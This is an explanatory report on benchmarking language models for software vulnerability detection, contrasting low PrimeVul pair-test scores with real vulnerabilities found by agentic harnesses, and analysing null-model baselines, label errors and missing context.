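# Why language models that fail function-level vulnerability benchmarks find real vulnerabilities as agents

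## What are function-level benchmarks and vulnerability-finding agents?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to crash the program, read private data or run their own code on someone else's machine. Researchers test whether language models can find vulnerabilities in two main ways. A function-level benchmark shows a model one function without the rest of the program and asks whether that function is vulnerable. In the other approach, the model works on a whole program as an agent. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running the program, sees the result, and then chooses the next action.

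The two methods can give very different results for the same model. In April 2026, *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 pairs of functions from the PrimeVul benchmark. Each pair holds a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Depending on the prompt, the model got between 13.6 and 23.2 percent of the pairs right, where coin flips would get about 25 percent. Two months earlier, on the day Anthropic released the model, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company had reported that it had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported another 22 in the Firefox browser.

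### A function and its caller

Programmers divide software into functions, named blocks of code that each do one job. Other code, known as the caller, runs a function by calling it and passing it the values it should work on. The function below is a made-up example in C, the language of much of the software discussed in this report.

```c
void greet(const char *name, size_t len)
{
    char buf[32];
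    memcpy(buf, name, len);
    buf[len] = '\0';
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The function sets aside 32 bytes of memory, copies `len` bytes of a name into them, adds a zero byte to mark the end of the text, and prints a greeting. Neither the function nor C itself checks that `len` is small enough. If `len` is 200, the copy runs past the 32 bytes and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to them. An attacker who chooses those extra bytes carefully may be able to take over the program.

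So is `greet` vulnerable? That depends on its callers. Suppose every one of them looks like this:

```c
if (len < 32)
    greet(name, len);
```

Then no name longer than 31 bytes ever reaches the function, and the overflow cannot happen. But if even one caller passes on a length straight from a network message, the program has a serious hole. The code of `greet` is the same in both cases. A flaw whose existence depends on code or conditions outside the function is a context-dependent vulnerability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives a real example, a function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite that divides by zero if its caller passes it a zero. The paper notes that every caller might already prevent this.

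Developers repair a vulnerability with a patch, a change to the code. A patch for `greet` could add a line inside the function that refuses long names, or add a check to the caller that lacks one. Version-control software stores each change as a commit, which records the lines added and removed and a short message. Once a flaw is public, it often also has a record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, each record contains an identification number, a brief description of the flaw and references such as advisories.

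### From fix commits to a benchmark

Function-level benchmarks are built from commits and CVE records, which show where someone found a real flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced PrimeVul, describes how the makers of most earlier datasets did this. They collected commits that fix vulnerabilities from public sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database and Debian's security tracker. For each function a commit changed, they labelled the old version vulnerable and the new version benign. They also labelled the functions it left unchanged as benign. A script can do this for hundreds of thousands of functions, far more than experts could check by hand.

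The recipe relies on security commits changing only vulnerable functions, but developers often tidy up neighbouring code in the same commit or adjust other functions to fit the fix. In the invented example, the labels also depend on where the developers put the missing check. If they put it inside `greet`, the recipe labels the old `greet` vulnerable. If they put it in the caller, the recipe labels the old caller vulnerable, and `greet` may go into the dataset as benign although the overflow happens there.

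For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged four earlier datasets, removed duplicates and tightened the rule for labeling a function vulnerable. A function qualified only if the commit changed no other function, if the database's description of the flaw named the function, or if the description named its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. This left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects.

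PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs, each made of a vulnerable function and its patched version, which share at least 80 percent of their text. In a pair test, the model sees the two versions separately and gives a verdict on each. The result counts as pair-correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. The other three outcomes are flagging both, clearing both, and getting the two reversed. This scoring keeps a model from doing well by calling every function vulnerable, since it would catch every flaw but get no pair right.

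Benchmark makers still work this way. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran models on five published pair benchmarks, four of which take their pairs from fix commits, and on their own pooled set of 5,705 pairs. For 1,541 of the pooled pairs, someone had reproduced the flaw by running the program. The labels for the rest come from commits. The prompt required the first line of each answer to be either "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". They asked about each version three times and took the majority answer. Walker's procedure was looser. He asked for a list of flaws and counted a pair as correct when the model listed at least one for the old version and none for the new.

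Like PrimeVul, most of the field treats vulnerability detection as a yes-or-no question about a single function. Risse and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection published in leading software-engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88 percent defined the task this way.

### What an agent does

An agent needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, divides up the work and checks the output. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, described an early harness called Naptime. Its code browser lets the model look up the source of any function and list the places that refer to it. The model can use a Python tool to do calculations and build complicated inputs. It can use a debugger to run the program on an input, stop at a chosen line and inspect values. A reporter tool lets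 it announce success or give up.

In the invented example, an agent might read `greet`, notice that nothing limits `len`, and search the repository for calls to `greet`. Suppose it finds that three callers check the length and a fourth, which handles network messages, does not. The agent can then test its guess that the fourth caller is unsafe by starting the program and sending it a message with a 200-byte name. If the program crashes in `greet`, the agent reports the flaw together with the message that triggers it. If nothing happens, the agent goes back to the code to find out why. An earlier function may be cutting long messages short, for example.

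A C program that writes past the end of an array may not crash, so testers build it with a sanitizer, a compiler option that makes the program stop and report when it misuses memory. The best known is AddressSanitizer. According to the *AddressSanitizer* page in the Clang manual, it typically halves a program's speed, stops the program at the first error it detects, and should not produce false alarms. An execution check runs the program on a proposed input to see whether the claimed fault occurs. In Naptime, a separate controller performs this check, so the model's claim alone is not enough to confirm a fault.

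An execution check with a sanitizer confirms that a memory error occurred on a given run, but not that an attacker could cause it. If an agent wrote its own small test program that called `greet` with a length of 200, it would get a genuine error report even if every caller in the real software checks the length. A sanitizer also misses flaws that involve no memory error, such as a missing password check. In the February report on Opus 4.6, Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors because they are comparatively easy to validate. They still had to triage the reported findings, sorting them into real, false, duplicate and unimportant. The model did a first round, and human researchers then validated each bug.

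People were finding bugs by running programs long before language models existed. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to find ones that crash it, and OpenSSF's *Fuzzing* (2025) traces the term to work that Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin published in 1990. An ordinary test compares a program's output with the correct output, which somebody has to work out first. A fuzzer only has to detect a crash, so it can try millions of inputs without supervision. It would probably find the hole in `greet` quickly, but it has more trouble with code that runs only when many conditions hold at once. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenSC, a smart-card utility, on a line that existing fuzzers rarely reached for this reason. Opus 4.6 found it by searching the source for a risky kind of function call. Agents can also use fuzzers. Anthropic's researchers supplied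 the model with them, and it tried fuzzing OpenSC first, without success.

### The two tasks side by side

The table compares a pair test with an agent's search for unknown bugs in real software.

| | Pair test | Agent searching real software |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One function without the rest of the program | A whole repository, usually with a program the agent can run |
| Output | A verdict, vulnerable or not | A bug report with an input that triggers the fault, or no report |
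| What counts as success | Flagging the vulnerable version and clearing the patched one | The fault occurs when the program runs, and reviewers judge it a real vulnerability |
| Cost of a false alarm | The whole pair counts as wrong | Computing time if the execution check catches it, a developer's time if nothing does |
| Number of attempts | One verdict per function, or the majority of a few | As many as the budget allows |
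| Is a bug known to exist? | Yes, in one version of each pair | No |

Benchmarks and agent searches can differ greatly in the number of attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searches with a later and stronger Anthropic model. A one-paragraph prompt essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. The researchers pointed each agent at a different file, and each run ended with either a bug report or a statement that no bug exists. They made about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. The search could succeed even if most of those runs failed, whereas every failure in a pair test lowers the score.

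Benchmarks and agent searches also differ in which mistakes people can see. A benchmark's answer key shows which flaws a model missed, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in OpenBSD, so a count of an agent's real finds comes without a count of its misses. An agent's false reports do get noticed, because a developer has to deal with them. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and Carlini and colleagues describe invented bugs from language models as a growing burden on them. The Firefox team told Ben Asher and colleagues that it trusted their reports because they came with a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the flaw and a proposed patch.

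A test can combine features from both columns. Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark of small artificial programs. The model had tools and repeated attempts, and it succeeded by making the program misbehave, but each program had a flaw planted in it. They warned that solving such exercises, where "there's always a bug", is a long way from autonomous research, where much of the work is finding the right place to look. Mixed experiments like this are useful because they vary some of the features in the table and keep others fixed.

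Early comparisons between the two kinds of result used different models as well as different tasks. The most-quoted low PrimeVul scores of 2024 came from OpenAI's GPT-4. Later that year, Big Sleep, an agent from Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unknown bug in the database engine SQLite. It is impossible to tell from those two results how much of the gap is due to the task and how much to the model. The Opus 4.6 results are better evidence on this point because they all come from one model. Even so, Walker gave it one function at a time at a medium reasoning setting, while Anthropic's researchers gave it a virtual machine, source code and debugging tools, so nearly every row of the table differed.

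## How close to chance do models score?

A pair score depends heavily on how often a model labels functions vulnerable, whether or not it can tell the two versions apart. Flipping a coin would label half of all functions vulnerable, but some models label nine in ten vulnerable and a few label almost none. It is therefore misleading to compare Walker's 13.6 to 23.2 percent with coin flipping and conclude that the models do worse, as Ding and colleagues did with GPT-4's score in 2024.

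### PrimeVul and the fall from 68 to 3

Language models seemed fairly good at this task until they were tested on PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues took StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on BigVul, one of the four datasets that went into PrimeVul. The trained model reached an F1 score of 68.26 on BigVul's own test functions but only 3.09 on PrimeVul's. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, so a low value of either pulls it down.

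Part of the old score came from test functions that also appeared in the training data, which a model can get right from memory. In BigVul, 12.7 percent of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of functions in the training set, and in another dataset, CVEfixes, 18.9 percent were. To remove duplicates from PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues stripped the spaces and line breaks from every function, hashed what remained, and kept one function per hash. An earlier dataset, DiverseVul, was also deduplicated, but without stripping the spacing first, and 3.3 percent of its test functions still had copies in the training set.

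Shuffling the data before splitting it causes another leak. A model may train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the vulnerable version. Developers also tend to fix the same mistake in several functions with one commit, and shuffling scatters those functions across the training and test sets. Ding and colleagues instead sorted the data by commit date. They used the oldest 80 percent for training, the next 10 percent for tuning and the newest 10 percent for testing, and kept all functions from a commit in the same set.

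The drop from 68 to 3 still exaggerates the effect of the cleaning. When Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul instead of BigVul, it scored 18.05 on the same test, so some of the drop came from moving a model between two datasets that label code differently. F1 also depends on how rare vulnerable functions are. A program that flagged every function would score about 5 on PrimeVul's test set, where 695 of 25,911 functions are vulnerable, but 67 on a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and benign functions. BigVul labels a larger share of its functions vulnerable than PrimeVul does, so the two F1 scores are not directly comparable.

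Accuracy is also a poor guide. StarCoder2 classified 97.09 percent of PrimeVul's test functions correctly in the run that scored 3.09, but labeling every function safe would also be right about 97 percent of the time. Pair tests avoid this problem because each pair contains one vulnerable function and one safe one.

### The four outcomes of a pair

The last column of the table shows how often each pair outcome occurred when Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a chain-of-thought prompt, which told it to reason step by step before answering.

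| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version | GPT-4, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | flagged | cleared | 12.94% |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | 54.26% |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | 24.47% |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | 8.33% |

This was the best result in the paper. Given two worked examples instead of the instruction to reason, GPT-4 got 5.14 percent of pairs right. StarCoder2, even after training on PrimeVul, got 2.30 percent, mostly because it cleared both versions in 88.30 percent of pairs. Ding and colleagues set these figures beside a run of random guesses, which got 22.70 percent, and concluded that GPT-4 did no better than guessing. (Their test had 564 pairs. Later studies use a release with 435.)

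### What would a model score if it ignored the patch?

Cichoń and Dmitruk use as their baseline a null model that flags each function with probability p, whatever the code looks like. Its verdicts on the two versions in a pair are independent, so it flags both with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². It gets the pair right, flagging the vulnerable version and clearing the other, with probability p(1 − p). It gets the pair reversed with the same probability, so the net score, pair-correct minus reversed, is zero for every p.

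F1, by contrast, rises as the null model flags more functions. The model flags a share p of the vulnerable functions, so its recall is p. On a balanced set, half of the functions it flags are vulnerable, so its precision is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2p/(1 + 2p).

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | 25% | 16% | 0% |
| Both flagged | 25% | 64% | 100% |
| Both cleared | 25% | 4% | 0% |
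| Reversed | 25% | 16% | 0% |
| Net score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 50 | 62 | 67 |

A model that flags functions at random gets at most 25 percent of pairs right, and it reaches that figure only if it flags exactly half of all functions. If it flags 95 percent of them, it gets just under 5 percent of pairs right. A model that flagged 95 percent of functions and scored 10 percent would therefore be well above chance for its flagging rate, even though it would score below the 25 percent expected from coin flips.

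Even p(1 − p) is often too high a baseline, because real models do not flag functions at random. For example, a crude detector that flags any function containing `memcpy` would flag both versions of the `greet` function, since both contain it. It would give the two versions the same verdict in nearly every other pair too, so its pair-correct and reversed rates would both be close to zero, even if it flagged half of all functions. More generally, suppose the chance of a flag differs from pair to pair but is the same for both versions within a pair. The pair-correct and reversed rates then both equal p(1 − p) minus the variance of that chance across pairs, where p is now its average. The rates can be anywhere from zero to p(1 − p), but they are always equal, so a model whose verdicts do not depend on the patch still has a net score of zero.

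The net score also equals the share of vulnerable versions that the model flags minus the share of patched versions that it flags, because pairs in which it flags both versions count once in each share and cancel out.

By this measure, GPT-4 was slightly better than chance in 2024. Its net score was 4.6 points, from 73 correct pairs against 47 reversed ones. If the patch had made no difference to its verdicts, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in fifty. Steenhoek, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found similar results for eleven models of the period on 50 pairs from SVEN, a dataset that experts had checked by hand. On average, the models failed to tell the buggy and fixed versions apart in 76 percent of cases. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on vulnerable functions and on fixed ones,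 ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, equivalent to net scores between 0 and 26 points. Steenhoek and colleagues preferred balanced accuracy to F1 because F1 rewards models that answer "vulnerable" to everything.

### Sixty-eight models against the null

Cichoń and Dmitruk published the broadest test of newer models in September 2026. They ran seven large models on 1,000 pairs from their pooled set and on 200 pairs from each of the five published benchmarks, except the smallest, where they used all 33. They also ran 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 pairs.

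On PrimeVul, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 got 9 percent of pairs right, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 8 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.3 got 18 percent. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with only 8 billion parameters, got 17 percent. The margin of error is about 5 points, but it is still odd that such a small model scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8.

The reversed rate explains much of it. Qwen3-8B reversed 11 percent of the PrimeVul pairs and Opus 4.8 reversed 4 percent, so their net scores were 6 and 5 points, which is a tie. The order changes on the larger pooled sample.

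| Pooled set, 1,000 pairs | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 52.4 |
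| Null model, p = 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 66.7 |

Opus 4.8 gave different verdicts on the two versions in only a fifth of the pairs. In those pairs, it flagged only the vulnerable version about nine times as often as it flagged only the fixed one. Its overall flag rate was 63 percent. A model flagging at random at that rate would flag both versions in 40 percent of pairs and clear both in 14 percent. Opus 4.8 flagged both in 53 percent and cleared both in 27 percent. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82 percent of pairs, so its verdicts differed in at most 18 percent.

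For 64 of the 68 models, the verdicts on the vulnerable and patched versions of a function agreed more often than independent verdicts would. Three of the other four flagged everything. The paper concludes that the verdict depends on the text the two versions share. For most of these models, the few lines that the patch changes seldom alter the verdict.

Of the 68 models, 65 score worse than a coin flip. By net score, however, 30 are clearly above zero, 37 cannot be distinguished from zero, and one is below. With 68 models and 95 percent intervals, one or two would fall below zero by luck. The 37 include models that flag almost nothing and models that flag everything. The 30 have net scores between 3 and 22 points and include all seven large models on the pooled draw. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters scored 20.5 and 21.9, level with Grok 4.3 and above Opus 4.8.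 Special training did not help, since the seven models their makers had tuned for security work scored between −3 and 4.

"Near chance" is therefore a fair description of most small open models, but too harsh for the best models, which do react to the patch, though on a minority of pairs. The test also ranks models poorly. Averaged over the six sets, Grok 4.3 and Opus 4.8 tie at 11.4 points, Qwen3-8B has 9.0 and GPT-5.2 has 5.6. Few people would accept that as a ranking of general ability, and Cichoń and Dmitruk warn that their results are weak evidence of which model is best.

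Ranking the models by F1 gives yet another order. A rank correlation is +1 when two measures put everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across the 42 combinations of the seven large models and six sets, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the both-flagged rate and only +0.16 with pair-correct, and the interval around the second figure includes zero. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets but got only 8 to 12 percent of pairs right on those five. On the pooled draw, its F1 of 67.2 was half a point above that of a program that flags everything. Qwen3-Coder, which often clears both versions, had the lowest F1 on every set, although its pair-correct rate was about the same as GPT-5.2's. Differences in F1 between models on a balanced function-level benchmark therefore mostly reflect how readily each model flags code as vulnerable.

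*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study from October, found similar results. It tested DeepSeek's Flash model on 187 PrimeVul pairs, chosen for short functions and for kinds of flaw that can be detected from the function's own code. With reasoning off, the model flagged 36 percent of all functions and 45 percent of the vulnerable ones, which implies that it flagged about 27 percent of the patched ones, a gap of 18 points. With reasoning on, it flagged 78 percent of the vulnerable functions and 64 percent of the patched ones, a gap of 14 points. Reasoning made the model flag more functions of both kinds, so a benchmark that reported only recall would have shown a large improvement.

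Cichoń and Dmitruk also checked whether their way of collecting answers had caused the low scores. They replaced the program that reads each answer's verdict line with other language models that read the full answer and decided what it concluded. This changed pair-correct by a median of 0.1 points, but by much more for a few models whose analysis contradicted their verdict line. Cutting GPT-5.2's output limit from 32,768 tokens to 1,024, the limit in PrimeVul's released set-up, left 19.3 percent of its answers without a verdict. On 90 pairs, however, the longer limit raised pair-correct by only about 2 points, which is within the noise.

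They did not vary the prompt, which they acknowledge as a gap. The functions are all in C or C++. Most of the pairs were public before the companies trained these models, so some models may have seen the fixes, but if so, it has not helped them much.

### Opus 4.6 under four prompts

Walker tested four prompt designs with Opus 4.6 on all 435 PrimeVul test pairs. The first asked only for a list of flaws, the second also asked for limited evidence, and the third asked for an extensive structured justification of each flaw. The fourth added a second instance of the model as a judge, which criticised the findings so that the original instance could revise or drop them. He ran each design three times and reported medians.

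The last row of the table below is the net score, which is the share of vulnerable versions with a finding minus the share of patched versions with one. It is approximate because it comes from medians over three runs.

| | No evidence | Limited evidence | Extensive justification | Justification and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | 13.6% | 19.3% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| Found the known flaw | 27.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
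| Vulnerable versions with a finding | 63.4% | 52.2% | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| Patched versions with a finding | 52.4% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Net score | 11.0 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.0 |

With 435 pairs, the margin of error on each net score is about 4 or 5 points, so Opus 4.6 was above chance under every prompt, including the one where it scored 13.6 percent. Asking for evidence helped mainly because the model then reported fewer vulnerabilities in patched code.

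The judge is a more doubtful improvement. It produced the best pair-correct rate, but the reversed rate (pair-correct minus the net score) also rose, from about 3 percent without the judge to about 9 percent with it. Adding randomness to the verdicts would raise both rates too, because some pairs that would otherwise get the same answer twice would get two different answers, and some of those would be correct by chance and others reversed.

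The repeated runs fit that explanation. With extensive justification alone, Opus 4.6 got 64 pairs right in all three runs and 117 in at least one. With the judge, it got only 49 right in all three runs but 175 in at least one. Its score with the judge stayed between 23.1 and 25.3 percent, but the pairs it got right changed from run to run.

The second row of the table counts a pair only if the model reported a flaw in the vulnerable version that matched the CVE record and the fix, and did not report that flaw in the patched version. Opus 4.6 met this standard on 25.1 to 28.5 percent of pairs. This is higher than its pair-correct score because a pair still counts when the model reports a different flaw in the patched version. Random flagging would almost never meet the standard, so this result is the strongest sign in Walker's data that Opus 4.6 understood some of these functions. Opus 4.6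 also judged the matches, using the CVE record and the fix. Walker compared 52 of those judgments with an expert's and found that 98.1 percent agreed.

Those other reports are hard to score. A patched function may contain a second, real flaw, and a pair test counts a correct report of it as a mistake. But in 15.6 to 27.4 percent of pairs, the model reported a flaw in the patched version but not in the old one, and Walker thinks it implausible that as many as one fix in four introduces a new vulnerability. Most of these reports were probably false alarms. His strictest count accepts a pair only if every finding in the old version concerns the known flaw and there are no findings in the new version. By that count, Opus 4.6 got between 8.7 and 16.1 percent of pairs right.

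Walker concludes that a model like Opus 4.6 needs a carefully engineered system around it. His employer, ZeroPath, makes the same argument to sell a code scanner built on language models. But he published his code and data, and his figures agree reasonably well with independent ones. Opus 4.8 scored lower on PrimeVul in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test than the older Opus 4.6 did in Walker's, though their net score of 5 points comes from 200 pairs and a different prompt. One model's pair-correct rate varied by almost 10 points across Walker's four prompts.

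### Scores since September 2026

No leading model released since Cichoń and Dmitruk's study appears to have a published pair score from a function-only test. The newest results come from detectors that give the model more than the function.

Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, ran three recent open models inside two such detectors on all 435 pairs. VulTriage gives the model general knowledge about types of flaw and a description of how data moves through the function. VulAgent has several agents propose flaws and check them against the project's code. Pair-correct rates ranged from 13.3 to 26.0 percent, and reversed rates from 6.9 to 11.3 percent. GLM-5.3-Flash in VulTriage had the best net score, 18.4 points. The makers of VulTriage had reported 33.8 percent pair-correct with GPT-4o, a much older model, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce that figure. When they asked one of the three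 models for a direct yes or no, with the function and a good deal of context in the prompt, its accuracy on PrimeVul's validation functions fell to chance.

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic announced on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), has the highest of these newer scores. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, tested it on 200 PrimeVul pairs. One agent proposed dangerous statements in the function, and a second tried to confirm or rule out each one. Both could search the rest of the repository, but neither could run the program. Opus 5.5 got 42 percent of pairs right and reversed 2.5 percent, a net score of 39.5 points. In 73 of its 84 correct pairs, it also confirmed a statement that was exploitable, for the right reason. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5.5 got 26 percent right, a net score of 21.5 points, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 29.5 percent right,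 a net score of 23 points. Wang and Huang had reported 64.4 percent earlier in 2026 for a detector called Phoenix, but Pinzger and colleagues point out that Phoenix used both versions of each test pair, along with the CVE description and the commit message, so its input included the answer.

Opus 5.5 scores far above chance by any measure, but like earlier models it often flags patched functions as vulnerable. It flagged 94 percent of the vulnerable functions and 54 percent of the patched ones. Access to the repository may account for some of the improvement, but the amount of searching does not explain how the models rank. At a medium reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 made about 7 tool calls per function and got 39 percent of pairs right, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made almost 60 and scored 10 points lower. Pinzger and colleagues did not run either model on the function alone, so their test does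 not measure how much the extra code helped Opus 5.5.

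## Can one function show whether a program is vulnerable?

A model can fail a function-level test because it reasons badly or because the function does not contain enough information to decide. Risse and colleagues argue that, in the datasets most researchers use, even an expert could almost never tell from a function alone whether it makes the program vulnerable. They also found that about half of the functions labelled vulnerable were not. Missing context and wrong labels both lower scores, but correcting the labels would not supply the missing context.

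### A division by zero in TensorFlow Lite

The TensorFlow Lite function mentioned earlier shows how the answer can be missing. It cuts an array into `num_splits` slices of equal size. In simplified form, it works like this:

```c
if (input_size % num_splits != 0)
    return ERROR;      /* the slices would be unequal */
slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
```

The first line divides the size of the array by the number of slices, `num_splits`, and checks the remainder. An array of 12 elements divides evenly into 4 slices of 3, but dividing it into 5 slices leaves a remainder of 2, so the function returns an error. If `num_splits` is 0, the line that was supposed to catch bad input divides by zero and crashes the program.

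The function doesn't prevent `num_splits` from being 0, but its code alone doesn't show whether a caller can pass that value. According to *CVE-2021-29599 Detail* (2021) in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker can craft a machine-learning model for which `num_splits` is 0, so a program that loads the attacker's model can crash. If TensorFlow Lite had rejected such models when loading them, the same code would have been harmless.

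### Three hundred functions checked by hand

To find out how common such cases are, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently examined all 300 functions, reading the commit that changed each one and the CVE report if there was one. The work took more than 150 hours.

They first decided whether the function really was the source of a vulnerability. They agreed on 82 percent of the functions and settled the rest by discussion. If developers could have fixed a flaw in either a function or its caller, the researchers counted only the called function as vulnerable. In the invented example from the start of this report, they would have counted `greet` as vulnerable and the careless caller as safe.

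Of the 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each dataset, only 39 in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul were vulnerable. The researchers could not decide on three functions, and the other 146 labels were wrong. For 71 of these, developers had changed the function only to fit a fix elsewhere, for instance by passing a buffer's size to a function that now required it. Another 41 were wrong because the dataset's makers had mistaken a commit for a vulnerability fix. Most of those were in Devign, whose makers chose commits by searching their messages for security-related words. The remaining 34 functions had edits unrelated to the fix, such as new comments or spacing.

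The researchers then checked whether a reader could identify the flaw in each of the 151 vulnerable functions without looking outside the function. They concluded that this was impossible in every case. The table combines the results from the three datasets and shows what else the reader would need.

| Missing information | Functions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of other functions | 73 | 48% | An overflow that depends on what a lookup function can return |
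| Values that callers pass in | 64 | 42% | A crash that happens only if a caller passes a null pointer |
| Global variables and macros | 9 | 6% | An overflow that exists only under some compile-time settings |
| Definitions of data types | 3 | 2% | A multiplication that overflows only if a menu item is large enough |
| The system the program runs on | 2 | 1% | A flaw that depends on which files are in a directory |

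They also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a reasonable program around each one in which the function would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded with 82. For example, in the program they wrote around `HTTP_Clone`, a function from the web cache Varnish, the function dereferences a null pointer and crashes.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because experts reading a lone function routinely rely on conventions about who must check what. For example, almost any C function that takes a pointer will crash if a caller passes a bad one, and programmers usually blame the caller for that. A benchmark's labels also depend on such conventions, but the prompt does not tell the model which ones apply.

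The figure of 151 out of 151 also reflects a strict standard. Researchers in static analysis, the study of code without running it, distinguish latent bugs, which depend on the caller, from manifest bugs, which do not. Risse and colleagues cite this distinction, so it is surprising that they found no manifest bugs.

### The best score a perfect judge could get

Wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect judge. Suppose a benchmark has ten pairs, and in four of them the developers only tidied up a function that was never vulnerable. The judge correctly says that neither version is vulnerable in those four pairs, but the answer key labels the earlier version vulnerable. The judge is therefore marked wrong on all four and scores 60 percent.

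Its F1 score is also reduced. The judge flags six of the ten functions labelled vulnerable and no others, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 60 percent, which gives an F1 of 75. Flagging every function would give an F1 of 67.

The next table repeats this calculation with measured label accuracies. It assumes that every function labelled benign is benign. The PrimeVul row uses the figures Ding and colleagues reported for their two labelling rules.

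| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels | Best possible pair-correct | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39% | 39% | 56 |
| Devign | 47% | 47% | 64 |
| DiverseVul | 65% | 65% | 79 |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | 86–92% | 92–96 |

With labels as poor as those of BigVul or Devign, a detector that is always right would get a lower F1 score on a balanced set than a program that flags every function as vulnerable. On BigVul, such a detector could reach only 56, but the best published technique, DeepDFA, scores 96. It can only have done this by predicting the labels, including the wrong ones.

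Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, with no information about the order of the words. It reached an F1 score of 86 on BigVul and 62 on Devign, where the best published technique scored 68. On DiverseVul it scored 11, against 48 for the best technique. BigVul's duplicated functions probably raised its score there, but a classifier trained without word order can hardly be finding vulnerabilities.

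Estimates of the error rate vary widely. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) found in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* that 20 to 71 percent of vulnerability labels in real-world datasets were inaccurate. They judged 80 percent of Devign's labels correct, while Risse and colleagues found 47 percent correct and Ding and colleagues 24 percent. Croft and colleagues' figure is higher partly because they also counted benign labels, which are more often right, and accepted a "vulnerable" label on a function that merely called a vulnerable one. Judging a label therefore raises the same question of whether to blame the function or its caller.

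### Does PrimeVul avoid the problem?

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to get better labels, and they largely succeeded. Three of them checked 50 randomly chosen functions labelled vulnerable under each of their two labelling rules, and decided by majority vote whether each label was correct. They judged 86 percent correct under the rule for functions that were the only one changed in a commit, and 92 percent under the rule that relies on the National Vulnerability Database's description. The margin of error is 8 to 10 points.

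A newer check gives a similar figure. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) applied nearly the same rules to flaws disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. Liu and Böhme examined 60 of the resulting functions by hand and discarded 10, so 83 percent of the labels were right. If PrimeVul's labels are about this good, label errors would lower a perfect judge's score by perhaps 10 or 15 points, which is too little to explain why Opus 4.8 got only 9 percent of PrimeVul pairs right.

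Even a correctly labeled function can lack the context needed to tell whether it is vulnerable. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from PrimeVul. One is `put_busid_priv`, a very short function in a Linux driver that releases a lock. The patch makes it check for a null pointer first. The old version looks like ordinary code and is dangerous only because other parts of the driver can call it with a null pointer after an error. The other example, from the MariaDB database, is a one-line function that reports whether an expression is constant. A wrong result does no harm inside the function, but it can crash MariaDB's query optimizer, which relies on it.

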